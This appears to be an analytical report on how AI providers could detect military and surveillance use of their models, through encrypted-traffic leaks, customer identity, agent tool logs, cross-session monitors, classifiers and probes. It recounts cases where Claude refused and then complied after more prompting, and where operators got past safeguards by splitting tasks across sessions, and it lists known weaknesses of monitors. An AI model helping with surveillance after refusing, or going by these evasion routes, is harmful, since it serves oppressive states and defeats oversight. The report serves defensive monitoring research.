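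The reviewer would still have to find out whose calls they were. Microsoft bans the mass surveillance of civilians, but recordings of a civilian population could take up the same space and pass through the same translation service as recordings of an enemy army's radio traffic. Microsoft dealt with this by giving the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. That is a sensible way to handle a flag when the provider has promised not to look inside the files, although it gives the customer time to move them.

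### What encrypted traffic gives away

Network traffic offers another way to learn about a customer's activity without opening messages. Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token, or small group of tokens, as soon as the model produces it. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the letters but barely disguises the length:

encrypted size = original size + C

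Each packet is larger than the data it contains by a small constant, C. If C is 100 bytes, packets of 103, 107 and 102 bytes contain 3, 7 and 2 bytes of data. The gaps between packets also show how quickly the model produced each piece.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether someone who saw only these sizes and gaps could work out the topic of a conversation. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about one topic, the legality of money laundering. For comparison, they took 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They put each money-laundering question to a chatbot 100 times and each of the others once, adding stray spaces so the provider would not reuse a stored answer. They did this with 28 models and recorded the encrypted replies.

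The researchers then trained three kinds of classifier to recognise the money-laundering conversations, keeping back 20 of the 100 versions for testing. They scored each classifier by its average precision across all levels of recall, where 100% is perfect. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Amazon's Nova Lite leaked the least, with a best score of 71%. For most models, packet sizes were much more revealing than timing.

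Suspicious questions rarely make up half of the traffic outside a laboratory, so McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well an eavesdropper would do if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that the eavesdropper could catch 20% of those conversations with no false alarms, and for eight of the 17, the eavesdropper could catch half. Detection was far less accurate for other models. With GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud, if a classifier were set to catch 20% of the target conversations, only about one in 250 of the conversations it flagged would concern money laundering (a precision of 0.4%).

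The perfect scores may overstate the classifiers' precision. Even if a classifier made no mistakes on all 11,716 innocent questions, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as one in 3,900, the upper end of a 95% confidence range. If there were one target conversation for every 10,000 innocent ones, that rate would produce two or three false alarms per target. A classifier that caught only 20% of the targets would then have a precision of about 7%, not 100%. Microsoft also warns in its blog post about the study, *Whisper Leak* (2025), that the precision figures are projections and depend on how much data the researchers collected and how varied it was. On the other hand, more training data improved the classifiers, and a real eavesdropper could watch the same person over many conversations.

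Several companies have since made eavesdropping harder. OpenAI added a field of random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, and Microsoft copied the method. Mistral introduced a similar field, and xAI also deployed protections. On one model hosted by Microsoft, random padding reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Even this small drop can matter, because a score in the low nineties can be nearly useless when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, the classifier scored 93.4% on the same model, and its projected precision was only 2.3% when it tried to catch a tenth of the targets. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its service impractical to exploit.

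McDonald and Bar Or tested two other defences. Sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most models, though GPT-4o mini still scored 94.8%. Adding fake packets lowered that model's score from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled traffic. None of the defences eliminated the leak.

### From money laundering to military work

A trigger for military use or surveillance would need to recognise a much broader subject than the one tested. The 100 test questions all asked, in different words, whether money laundering is illegal. A chatbot probably gives much the same answer each time, so the classifier may have learned the pattern of that answer rather than the general subject of financial crime. The comparison questions covered cell division, coding courses and love. McDonald and Bar Or did not test whether the classifier could distinguish money laundering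 from a related subject such as tax avoidance, and they note that nobody had yet explored widening the target to a set of related questions.

"Military" is at least as broad a category in conversation as in company rules, since it also covers veterans' pensions and school essays on the Battle of Stalingrad. A traffic classifier might learn to spot a specific question, such as how to fit a grenade to a particular drone, if the answers followed a standard form. Surveillance would be even harder to spot, because a program that maps phones would arrive in packets of much the same sizes whoever asked for it.

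*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) uses 60,000 chatbot conversations and 2,838 runs by teams of AI agents to study whether encrypted traffic reveals the category of a prompt or the task of a team. This is closer than earlier work to what a trigger would need, though a category such as programming or translation still does not reveal a purpose. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on the unauthorised use of AI agents inside companies, reviews similar experiments. In one, researchers identified the model behind the traffic with 97.7% accuracy, with each model given equal weight. The review also notes that somebody has to capture traffic along its route and train a separate classifier for each provider and agent, and that the result is a probability that does not identify the user.

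An AI provider has little use for this technique because it already has the unencrypted conversation and can run a classifier on the text. The technique is more useful to parties that carry the traffic but cannot read it, such as internet companies, employers and governments. McDonald and Bar Or therefore present it as an attack, and they worry about people who discuss protest or banned material under an oppressive government. A trigger against surveillance that relied on the leak would itself be a form of surveillance, and it would stop working as providers closed the leak.

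### Knowing who the customer is

Knowing a customer's identity gives a provider information that it cannot get from traffic patterns or chip telemetry. The leaked sales records analysed by +972 Magazine list purchases by the Israeli air force's Ofek Unit, which manages databases of potential targets for airstrikes. A provider can recognise that customer as military without a classifier. The customer's identity also determines which rules apply, including any exceptions in a government contract.

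However, the name on the bill is often not the user's. The Israeli army bought GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure rather than from OpenAI, which said it had no partnership with the army. Searching OpenAI's direct customers for military names would presumably have missed the army, because the direct customer was Microsoft. A developer has the same problem with any company that resells access to its model, unless the contract requires the reseller to pass on information about its customers.

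Contractors are even harder to identify. Microsoft said in its May 2025 statement that armies typically do this kind of surveillance with their own software or with applications from defence suppliers. A supplier may serve hospitals and armies from the same account, so blocking that account would cut off both. Mednick and colleagues name Palantir, a data-analysis company that works with Microsoft on US defence contracts and also supplies AI systems for Israel's war effort. Palantir is well known for military work, but a small subcontractor that labels aerial photographs might appear in a provider's records as an ordinary software firm.

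Customers can also divide their work among providers. Google and Amazon sell cloud services to Israel's government under a separate $1.2 billion contract, so no single company sees everything the army does. About a third of the army's purchases in the leaked records were for systems cut off from the internet. The provider of such a system may know what it sold but not how much the customer uses it.

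Users can easily fake their location. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through another computer, often in another country, and the provider sees only that computer's address. A sign-in from an unexpected country is weak evidence of deception, because many honest people use VPNs for privacy. Microsoft recommends them to users worried about Whisper Leak. The location of the data can also mislead, as with an Israeli archive in the Netherlands.

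Identity checks work best on customers who have no reason to hide their identity or who hide it carelessly. A front company with a plausible website, a valid payment card and a local VPN address could pass most of them. Links between accounts might still expose it, but only if its operators reuse a card, a device or an administrator's email address.

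## What the agent does: tool calls, data flows and repeated routines

A front company can pass an identity check with a convincing website, but it still has to do the work it signed up for. If it gives that work to an AI agent, the provider can log most of the steps. Unlike an invoice or a power meter, the log can show how many records each search returned and where the agent sent the results.

Actions therefore reveal function better than the other activity-level signals do, but a provider must read some content, such as a table's column headings, to use actions as a signal.

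### From a log to a score

To build a trigger at this level, a provider would first record the time, data source and amount of data for every tool call. It would then link each account's sessions (separate conversations or agent runs), and link accounts that share a payment card, device or network address. Next, it would compare the whole sequence of tool calls with a pattern that experts have written in advance. In a plausible surveillance pattern, the agent collects posts or records in bulk, matches them to real people, scores those people and sends regular reports to an authority. Finally, the provider would add up the matches and compare the total with a threshold.

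Suppose a provider gives an account one point for bulk collection, two for identity matching, three for scoring people and three for regular reports to an authority, and sends any account with six or more points to a reviewer. A secret police bureau that does all four scores nine. A marketing firm that collects posts about a soft drink and counts the complaints scores one. But a bank's fraud team can also score nine, because it screens payments in bulk, links them to customers, gives each customer a risk score and reports suspicious payments to the financial authorities, as many countries require. The provider could not tell the bank from the bureau by these steps alone, but it could exempt banks whose identity it has verified.

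### One company's catch

The most detailed public evidence about such routines is Anthropic's report on the misuse of its models, which The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* dates to 10 September 2026. The report covers only the cases Anthropic considered the most notable and novel of those it had found. It does not estimate how many operations Anthropic missed or how many innocent accounts its investigators looked into, so nobody outside the company can calculate the recall or false-positive rate of its methods.

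The cases may also lean towards careless operators. In discussing biology, Anthropic says that open malicious intent is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor, since more capable ones make their requests look harmless. Press coverage adds little. The Next Web summarises the company's document, and Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* adds an interview with Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence. However, outside evidence supports one surveillance case, a platform that sorted social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf by location and politics. Anthropic attributes the platform to a commercial vendor called S2T. Its functions closely match those in a company brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories found among leaked Colombian military files in 2023.

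### Surveillance as a daily routine

"Stability maintenance" is the Chinese party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Anthropic banned a cluster of accounts that ran three such operations, and linked the accounts to municipal police and state security bodies. A cyber police unit used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to follow online opinion, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. A user connected with a police academy asked Claude to work through a weekly stability report. Claude refused at first, but after more prompting wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", with measures such as coercive summonses and close monitoring of their movements. A local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings about dissidents abroad and turned the workflow into a manual for the rest of the office. The bureau also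 asked Claude for details of protest venues, including the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

Together, these operations left traces of nearly every step in the surveillance pattern, along with official templates and enforcement categories that have few innocent uses. Even so, one user got past a refusal, and in another operation Claude complied across many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic does not explain what exposed the accounts, but it did notice that two of the operations reached its service through the same commercial VPN server. A shared server can help link accounts, but legitimate customers of the VPN also use it.

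*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for near-duplicates of requests that a model has already refused, and for sudden shifts in a session's topic. The first check would take little extra work and might have flagged the police academy user, who came back for the same report after a refusal. It might also flag a nurse who repeats a question about overdoses that the model refused by mistake, so a repeated request makes more sense as one factor in a score than as grounds for a ban.

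A regular routine is another clue to government use. A second Chinese operation, probably a contractor with government clients, gave Claude 15 to 30 or more news articles a day, had it score each one for political sensitivity and received a finished government briefing. Anthropic took the volume as a sign of bureaucracy rather than one person's curiosity. Some of the briefings recommended enforcement actions that only a state could carry out, which is much better evidence than the volume. In Axios, Klein describes such users as "automating parts of the job within the intel apparatus", which tends to look like other office work.

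The most similar innocent routine is brand monitoring, in which a marketing agency also collects posts every night, rates their tone and sends a client a summary each morning. The names overlap too. IT Brew (2025) quotes OpenAI on a banned user who wanted promotional materials and project plans for a "social media listening tool", supposedly for a government client, and marketers use "social listening" to mean following what people say about a brand. One difference is that the police rate whoever wrote the posts, whereas the agency mostly rates the posts themselves. The S2T platform, for example, took posts in batches of about 25 and returned each author's location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating. A column for political leaning ought to count as stronger evidence of surveillance than the number of posts, but it would not be conclusive, because election campaigns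 also sort voters this way.

Surveillance operations and journalists both build files on people. An Iran-linked actor used Claude to run an automated tool that profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora from open sources. Another Chinese operation compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong practitioners, using a template with a space for each target's scandals and points of leverage. An investigative reporter looking into a minister searches many of the same public registers and also looks for scandals.

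Researchers also use AI agents to profile people. For a privacy audit, *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) had agents assemble facts, web addresses and photographs about 30 computer scientists, all of whom had agreed by email to take part. A monitor that saw only the searches could not have detected that agreement. Anthropic's rule depends on consent, so the audit complied with it and the Iranian profiling did not, although their tool calls might look much alike.

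### Surveillance as a software project

The routines above passed their data through the model, where the provider could monitor it. A customer who only wants help writing software leaves less evidence. In Mali, one subscriber used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Anthropic believes the subscriber was an independent consultant in Bamako who worked with the state intelligence service. The platform can produce a dossier on any phone number, keep watch lists and match people against national registers.

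The finished platform runs on the customer's own machines with local models, and Claude did not analyse the dossiers. The calls and messages of millions of people therefore did not have to pass through Anthropic's systems, and a trigger that counted phone records might have detected none. Anthropic could see the design work, during which the customer had the warrant requirement removed from the part of the software that writes dossiers. That instruction may have been more informative than the rest of the long coding project. A telephone company's engineers handle the same kinds of records, and suppliers of lawful interception systems write software with similar functions, but those suppliers have good reason to keep the warrant check. Anthropic mentions no refusals in this case and does not say how it found the account. It banned the account too late to affect the platform, which was already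 installed.

In the Iranian case, Claude was used both to build software and to analyse data. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it associates with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. This unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, based in the city of Qom, used Claude for its engineering work. Its main product was a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times utility while harvesting the identities of social media users.

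The two units shared no code or staff, but both built software for the same central system, called Arman. A person's file in Arman held their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, plus a tab labelled "action". A provider could have used this common system to connect the units even if they shared no payment details. But without the field for beliefs, Arman's files would resemble ordinary case-management files. A probation service also keeps identity numbers, criminal records and a list of next actions, and a developer building its search page would make much the same requests to the agent.

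Claude refused the units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but many of their requests for surveillance software went through. Claude also refused nine out of ten of the overtly malicious requests from another Iranian actor, who built tools for spying on people inside the country, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent once the actor split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions. Safeguards that judge individual requests can be expected to produce this pattern, because the purpose of "Profile this dissident" is clear from its wording, while a request for a form that searches by phone number could come from a delivery company.

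A small test also found that ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 undisguised surveillance requests. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, submitted the requests through the public website between March and May 2026 and judged every answer by hand. ChatGPT helped with six of the seven requests about planning surveillance infrastructure, such as camera networks, but with only two of the seven for automated systems that would collect data, score people and raise alerts with little human review. Hussain chose the requests to cover a wide range of tasks, so the totals do not estimate how often ChatGPT complies in general, and differences in wording could explain much of the gap between two groups of seven.

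OpenAI has also found users asking for help at the planning stage. One wanted help with a social media "probe" that would supposedly scan six platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. According to OpenAI, that user did not run the monitoring through its model, and the company could not verify whether any Chinese government body had used the tool. A second user wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs whom the authorities class as high-risk. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes another banned cluster, probably from China, that asked for political cartoons, edited work reports and help designing social media monitoring systems. A trigger that waits for bulk collection or identity matching would miss a proposal, which involves neither and whose purpose can be recognized only by reading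 it.

### Weapons code and its civilian relatives

Weapons developers who use AI spend much of their time on ordinary engineering. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to work on guidance and control software for three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of other missiles. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The cell hid what the software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed its aim. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but not all. Anthropic found the cell during internal investigations into suspected weapons development, though it does not say what prompted them. It has since launched classifiers to detect weapons work.

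Part of the project adapted an open-source autopilot, and civilian drone makers use such software too. When the cell test-fired a rocket and the test apparently failed, the engineers asked Claude why within hours. A company whose crop-spraying drone had just crashed would do the same. The declared range of 2,000 kilometres has no harmless equivalent, but a customer can avoid mentioning a figure like that.

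A group of Russian freelancers set out to build a swarm of explosive drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The group sorted the objects in its training images into "enemy" and "friendly", used Ukrainian combat footage and repeatedly entered the same coordinate in Donetsk Oblast as its demonstration target. It also loaded code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic again says that internal investigations found the activity, and reports no blocked requests. Most of the group's tasks have civilian versions. Search-and-rescue drones also need to recognise people from the air, and light-show drones need to coordinate with one another. The labels, coordinates and detonation commands revealed the group's purpose, and a log of only tool names and file sizes would have omitted them.

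Anthropic linked nine accounts to this group, eight of which had done only ordinary freelance work. A trigger applied to each account separately should have flagged only the ninth. Once the provider links the accounts, suspicion of one extends to all nine. In its weapons development cases, Anthropic banned every account it could link to the actor, presumably including those eight. That is defensible when the same few people control all the accounts. If the only link were a shared office network or a rented server, the same policy could cut off freelancers who had never heard of the drone project.

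Sometimes a project's purpose becomes clear only late in the work. A Chinese defence researcher used Claude to develop 12 versions of a program for jamming radars and suppressing air defences, and partway through changed the program's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic partly describes its evidence in this case, saying that account metadata and content flagged by its safeguards pointed to Chinese research institutions, including one belonging to the army.

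Buying parts is even harder to recognise. An employee who identified himself as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. An automated system gathered prices for about 40 items per tender. Anthropic concedes that each request seemed "individually mundane", and any large company's purchasing department would produce a similar log. He was also arranging to build a hospital, though it was for a National Guard unit. But he also had Claude write briefings for his director that openly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls.

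Intelligence work can also resemble defence journalism. A Chinese user who described himself as a defence intelligence writer spent dozens of sessions on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers. He worked from public sources, ranked them by credibility and drafted requests asking a foreign military office to release documents. A reporter on a defence magazine might do the same, but this writer's briefings were for restricted circulation among senior party, military or security officials. A provider can see this difference only if the user says who the readers are or has the agent send the document.

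### Joining sessions and accounts

Splitting work across sessions defeats a monitor that starts afresh with each conversation. Several research groups have therefore tested monitors with memory across sessions. The forbidden tasks in their tests were mostly hacking and fraud, and none involved surveillance.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, keep a running list of what each user has obtained. Experts first break a forbidden project into components. After every session, a language model reads the AI's answers, ignoring what the user claimed to want, and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). The system then combines the sessions so that a 1 stays a 1 forever. If a surveillance project had four components, the record might develop like this:

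| | Import call records | Match numbers to names | Keep a watch list | Write dossiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 2 (holiday planning) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Running total | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The user now has two of the four components, and the provider decides how many should trigger a flag. Harmless sessions in between do not lower this count, though they would lower an average.

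In a test with 336 scenarios, Magnet had a recall of 75.0%, against 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session alone. The simpler monitor had a precision of 96.2%, and the published scores imply about 95% for Magnet, so adding memory reduced precision only slightly in this test. However, the test set was balanced, and offenders are much rarer among real customers. The test also covered only two kinds of harm, phishing and making an incendiary device, and assumed that each offender kept to one user account. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that the method finds only projects that an expert has broken down into steps beforehand. An expert could certainly list the steps for a platform like Mali's, but the work of a mobile network's own fraud department might match most of them.

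Detecting an offender who uses many accounts requires a different method. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes software that first gives every request a suspicion score. It then converts the conversation into a list of numbers, with similar conversations getting similar lists, and clusters it with the most similar conversations from any account. When a cluster contains enough mildly suspicious conversations, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. Most requests never reach the language model, so about 99% of traffic is barely delayed.

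The researchers hid hacking campaigns among harmless conversations, mostly with coding agents, and compared their monitor with one that saw a single conversation at a time. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor blocked at least one of its requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
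| 10 | Linked across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linked across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Linking helped in both settings, but recall was lower with more harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage of linking narrows as that traffic grows very large. A big provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Even at 100 to one, a stream with 272 harmful conversations contained 27,200 harmless ones, and a false-positive rate of 1.47% would mean about 400 of those were interrupted.

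Surveillance software could be harder to cluster than hacking. The pieces of a hacking campaign share a target and tend to resemble one another, but a surveillance platform consists of search pages, databases and map displays, which would be grouped with similar components built by other people. This is a guess, since nobody has published an experiment that tests it.

Timing also matters for a trigger that stops the work. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 records of agents at work. For each harmful task, they marked the stretch from the agent's first harmful commitment to the step that completed the goal. They compared monitors of the agent's actions with monitors of the conversation's content.

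When a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, a monitor that followed the agent's actions and a counterpart that followed content were about equally good at telling harmful records from harmless ones. The action monitor had a 95% chance of scoring a randomly chosen harmful record above a harmless one, and the content monitor had a 96% chance. The action monitor had better timing, with its first flag inside the marked stretch in 43% of cases, compared with 17% for the content monitor. It was also far better when the harmful instruction came from a tampered email or web page instead of the user, scoring 98.5% while the content monitor did little better than chance. This could matter to an honest customer whose agent an outsider has hijacked to copy personal data.

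The monitors that judged actions raised their first flag inside the marked stretch in only 33% to 50% of the split-up tasks. Most of the misses came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag is tolerable if it goes to a reviewer, but an automatic halt at that point could stop innocent work. The action monitors also reacted to how a request sounded. When the agent refused at the first harmful step and so did nothing wrong, most versions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the records. Pramod and colleagues used a single model to write all the agents' replies and simulate their tools, so real logs may give different results.

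A company can link only the activity on its own systems, so it misses work done elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some operators use different AI models at different stages of their work. The Chinese researcher with the Taiwan scenario had connected his program to a model running on his own network, so no provider has its logs.

### Recognising an operation again

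Providers can more easily detect a banned operator who returns, because they can look for a behavioural signature, a recurring pattern of actions that identifies a known operation. Anthropic's clearest examples come from propaganda. A man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news, and his program always asked for 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts. A new account that asks for exactly this combination in Bengali is very probably his. Anthropic expected him to return and built detections around his habits. Providers could use the same method to detect the Chinese surveillance briefings, which had fixed templates, standard vocabulary and a daily schedule.

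Signatures are precise because they are narrow. They don't help find an operation for the first time, and the man in Bangladesh could evade a signature that matches his exact request by asking for 16 headlines. A looser signature would still match him, but it would also match more unrelated people.

A signature based on a repeated routine can also flag activity it was not meant to catch, as a case from Kenya shows. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an account that produced political posts in batches of exactly 50, written to look like the spontaneous views of ordinary citizens. Some praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The same person used the template word for word to advertise retail brands. The advertisements also posed as posts by ordinary people, but they were not part of a political campaign. A signature based on the template and the batch size would have flagged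 both the political posts and the advertisements.

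## Reading the content: the monitoring providers already use, and how triggers compare

Anyone who reads the Kenyan account's posts can tell the political messages from the advertisements. Providers already do a lot of this reading, mostly by machine. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic's system. Anthropic trains the model to refuse some requests, classifiers check conversations as they happen, a later stage reviews many conversations together, and human investigators study the most severe misuse. A functional trigger would add to these layers, so its value depends on what this monitoring misses.

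### Refusals

The cheapest safeguard to run is the model's own refusal, because it needs no extra software. Developers train the model to decline certain requests. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept (2026) asked for help prioritising targets for drone strikes.

Refusals depend heavily on how a request sounds, because the model cannot check most of what users say about themselves. Models also refuse many legitimate questions from soldiers, according to *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), and paperwork for OpenAI's Pentagon contract calls for "minimal refusal rates". In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) consider current training methods too easy to defeat, which is why Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also monitors requests separately.

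### Classifiers that follow the conversation

Most of Anthropic's real-time classifiers are versions of Claude, each looking for one kind of violation while the conversation continues. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to write spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer. In a narrow set of cases, the system stops the answer.

The best published figures are for classifiers aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To train them, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what customers may ask, and has a model write examples of allowed and forbidden requests. Claude should help with chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which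 are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

That version read prompts and answers separately, so an attacker could explain a code in the prompt and get an answer that looked innocent by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a classifier that reads each part of the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Hired attackers found serious weaknesses half as often, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

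To reduce the cost, the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front. It checks everything and passes about 10% of conversations to the expensive classifier. The cheap one costs about a third as much per conversation, so if the expensive one costs 1, the average is:

1/3 + 10% × 1 ≈ 0.43

Using the two classifiers together takes less than half as much compute as running the heavier one on everything. Many false alarms from the lighter classifier are acceptable, because they lead only to a closer look.

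The final version needs even less extra computing, roughly 1% according to Anthropic. Over a month of one Claude model's traffic, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one serious weakness, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on the previous version. At that earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would have found between one and two, so the newer version clearly needs less computing but is not clearly harder to break.

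These error rates may not carry over to conventional weapons or surveillance, because many honest customers need software that tracks a moving car or searches a register of names, while few need detailed instructions for making nerve gas.

### Probes inside the model

The final system uses a probe as its first stage. While a language model reads a prompt, it converts each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it uses to work out the answer. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the words. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

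score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The x values are the activations. The weights w and the constant b come from training on prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that theirs cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to judge each prompt.

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe that averages scores across a whole prompt can miss an attack if the prompt is long. Suppose ten consecutive suspicious tokens score 5 each and the other 99,990 tokens score −1 each. The average is about −1, well below a threshold of zero, so the probe misses the attack. If the probe instead averages every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, the prompt scores 5 and the probe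 catches the attack. In tests, a simple averaging probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, while a more elaborate probe that used short runs missed 3%. A search for one revealing instruction in a long coding project, such as an instruction to remove the warrant requirement in Mali, would face the same problem.

The researchers compared this better probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a classifier. The results differ greatly between ordinary requests and harmless ones that resemble attacks:

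| Share judged wrongly | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Direct requests for attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that develop over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised as part of a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Part of this pattern was deliberate. When the researchers set the probe's threshold, they counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a security question. This weighting makes sense for Gemini as a whole because attacks are rare, but it makes less sense to a security consultant, whose harmless questions set off the probe about ten times as often as other people's.

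A weapons or surveillance classifier would probably have the same weakness. A provider could truthfully advertise a false-positive rate below 1% on ordinary traffic, but a drone-mapping company or a defence magazine would see a rate closer to the one for look-alikes.

Google also tested a two-stage system. The probe classified the clear cases and sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Google drew on the study for the probes it now runs on Gemini.

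### Reviewing many conversations together

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. Anthropic uses the term "hierarchical summarisation" for a method in which a model summarises each interaction, then examines the summaries together for signs of misuse by the account. This happens too late to stop the first answer, but it can identify a propaganda campaign whose individual posts look harmless.

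Human investigators handle the most severe cases. Anthropic says they look for unusual spikes in an account's activity, compare the company's records with outside reports, and watch social media and hacker forums. The system therefore already includes activity-level triggers, but they lead to an investigation rather than an automatic halt.

OpenAI's threat reports show what investigators can learn by reading users' conversations. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the politician Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

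Other reports that the user wanted edited described a much larger programme, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Its tactics included publishing dissidents' personal details and posing as US immigration officials to intimidate one dissident. A log of the account's activity would mostly have shown someone editing office documents. OpenAI learned from the text about operations that took place almost entirely on other systems, and its investigators then found matching hashtags and fake accounts online.

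OpenAI could not have monitored the surveillance itself. According to the user's reports, the teams did their monitoring and profiling mainly with open-weight models on their own machines. One report named the language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in pictures. OpenAI could not confirm this.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a later case, in which users behind the cluster of accounts that made political cartoons asked for a monitoring system. It would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download videos for analysis and send risk warnings. ChatGPT partly complied, writing about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data without explaining how to collect it. Much of the advice was presumably general enough to apply to an ordinary customer database.

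The users' vocabulary revealed more about them than their volume of use did. They repeatedly asked for risk assessments of protests, crowd movements in Shanghai, school bullying and petitions to the authorities, using terms typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish who employed them.

Text can reveal the purpose of a request only if the writer knows that purpose. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives used to hire people in Latin America. The employees apparently believed the centre was genuine. If one of them had asked a chatbot for help, the request would have been sincere, and no classifier could have found the Russian connection in it.

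### Classifiers for nuclear and conventional weapons

In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, built a classifier to detect conversations about making them. NNSA staff, who had spent a year testing Claude for dangerous answers, gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish weapons work from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They tested the classifier on several hundred invented prompts because the agency had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its customers' data.

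The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. The remaining 5.2% were harmful conversations that it missed. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first described them as harmless conversations wrongly flagged, but Axios later corrected the story.

The perfect score on harmless prompts is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic also reports that 96.2% of all labels were right, so 3.8% were wrong. Every mistake was a missed weapons query, which makes it possible to calculate the share p of test prompts that concerned weapons:

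5.2% × p = 3.8%, so p ≈ 73%

Only about 27% of the prompts were harmless, or about 108 if there were 400 in total. Finding no false positives in such a small sample leaves room for error, as with the perfect scores in the Whisper Leak study, and the true false-positive rate could be almost 3%.

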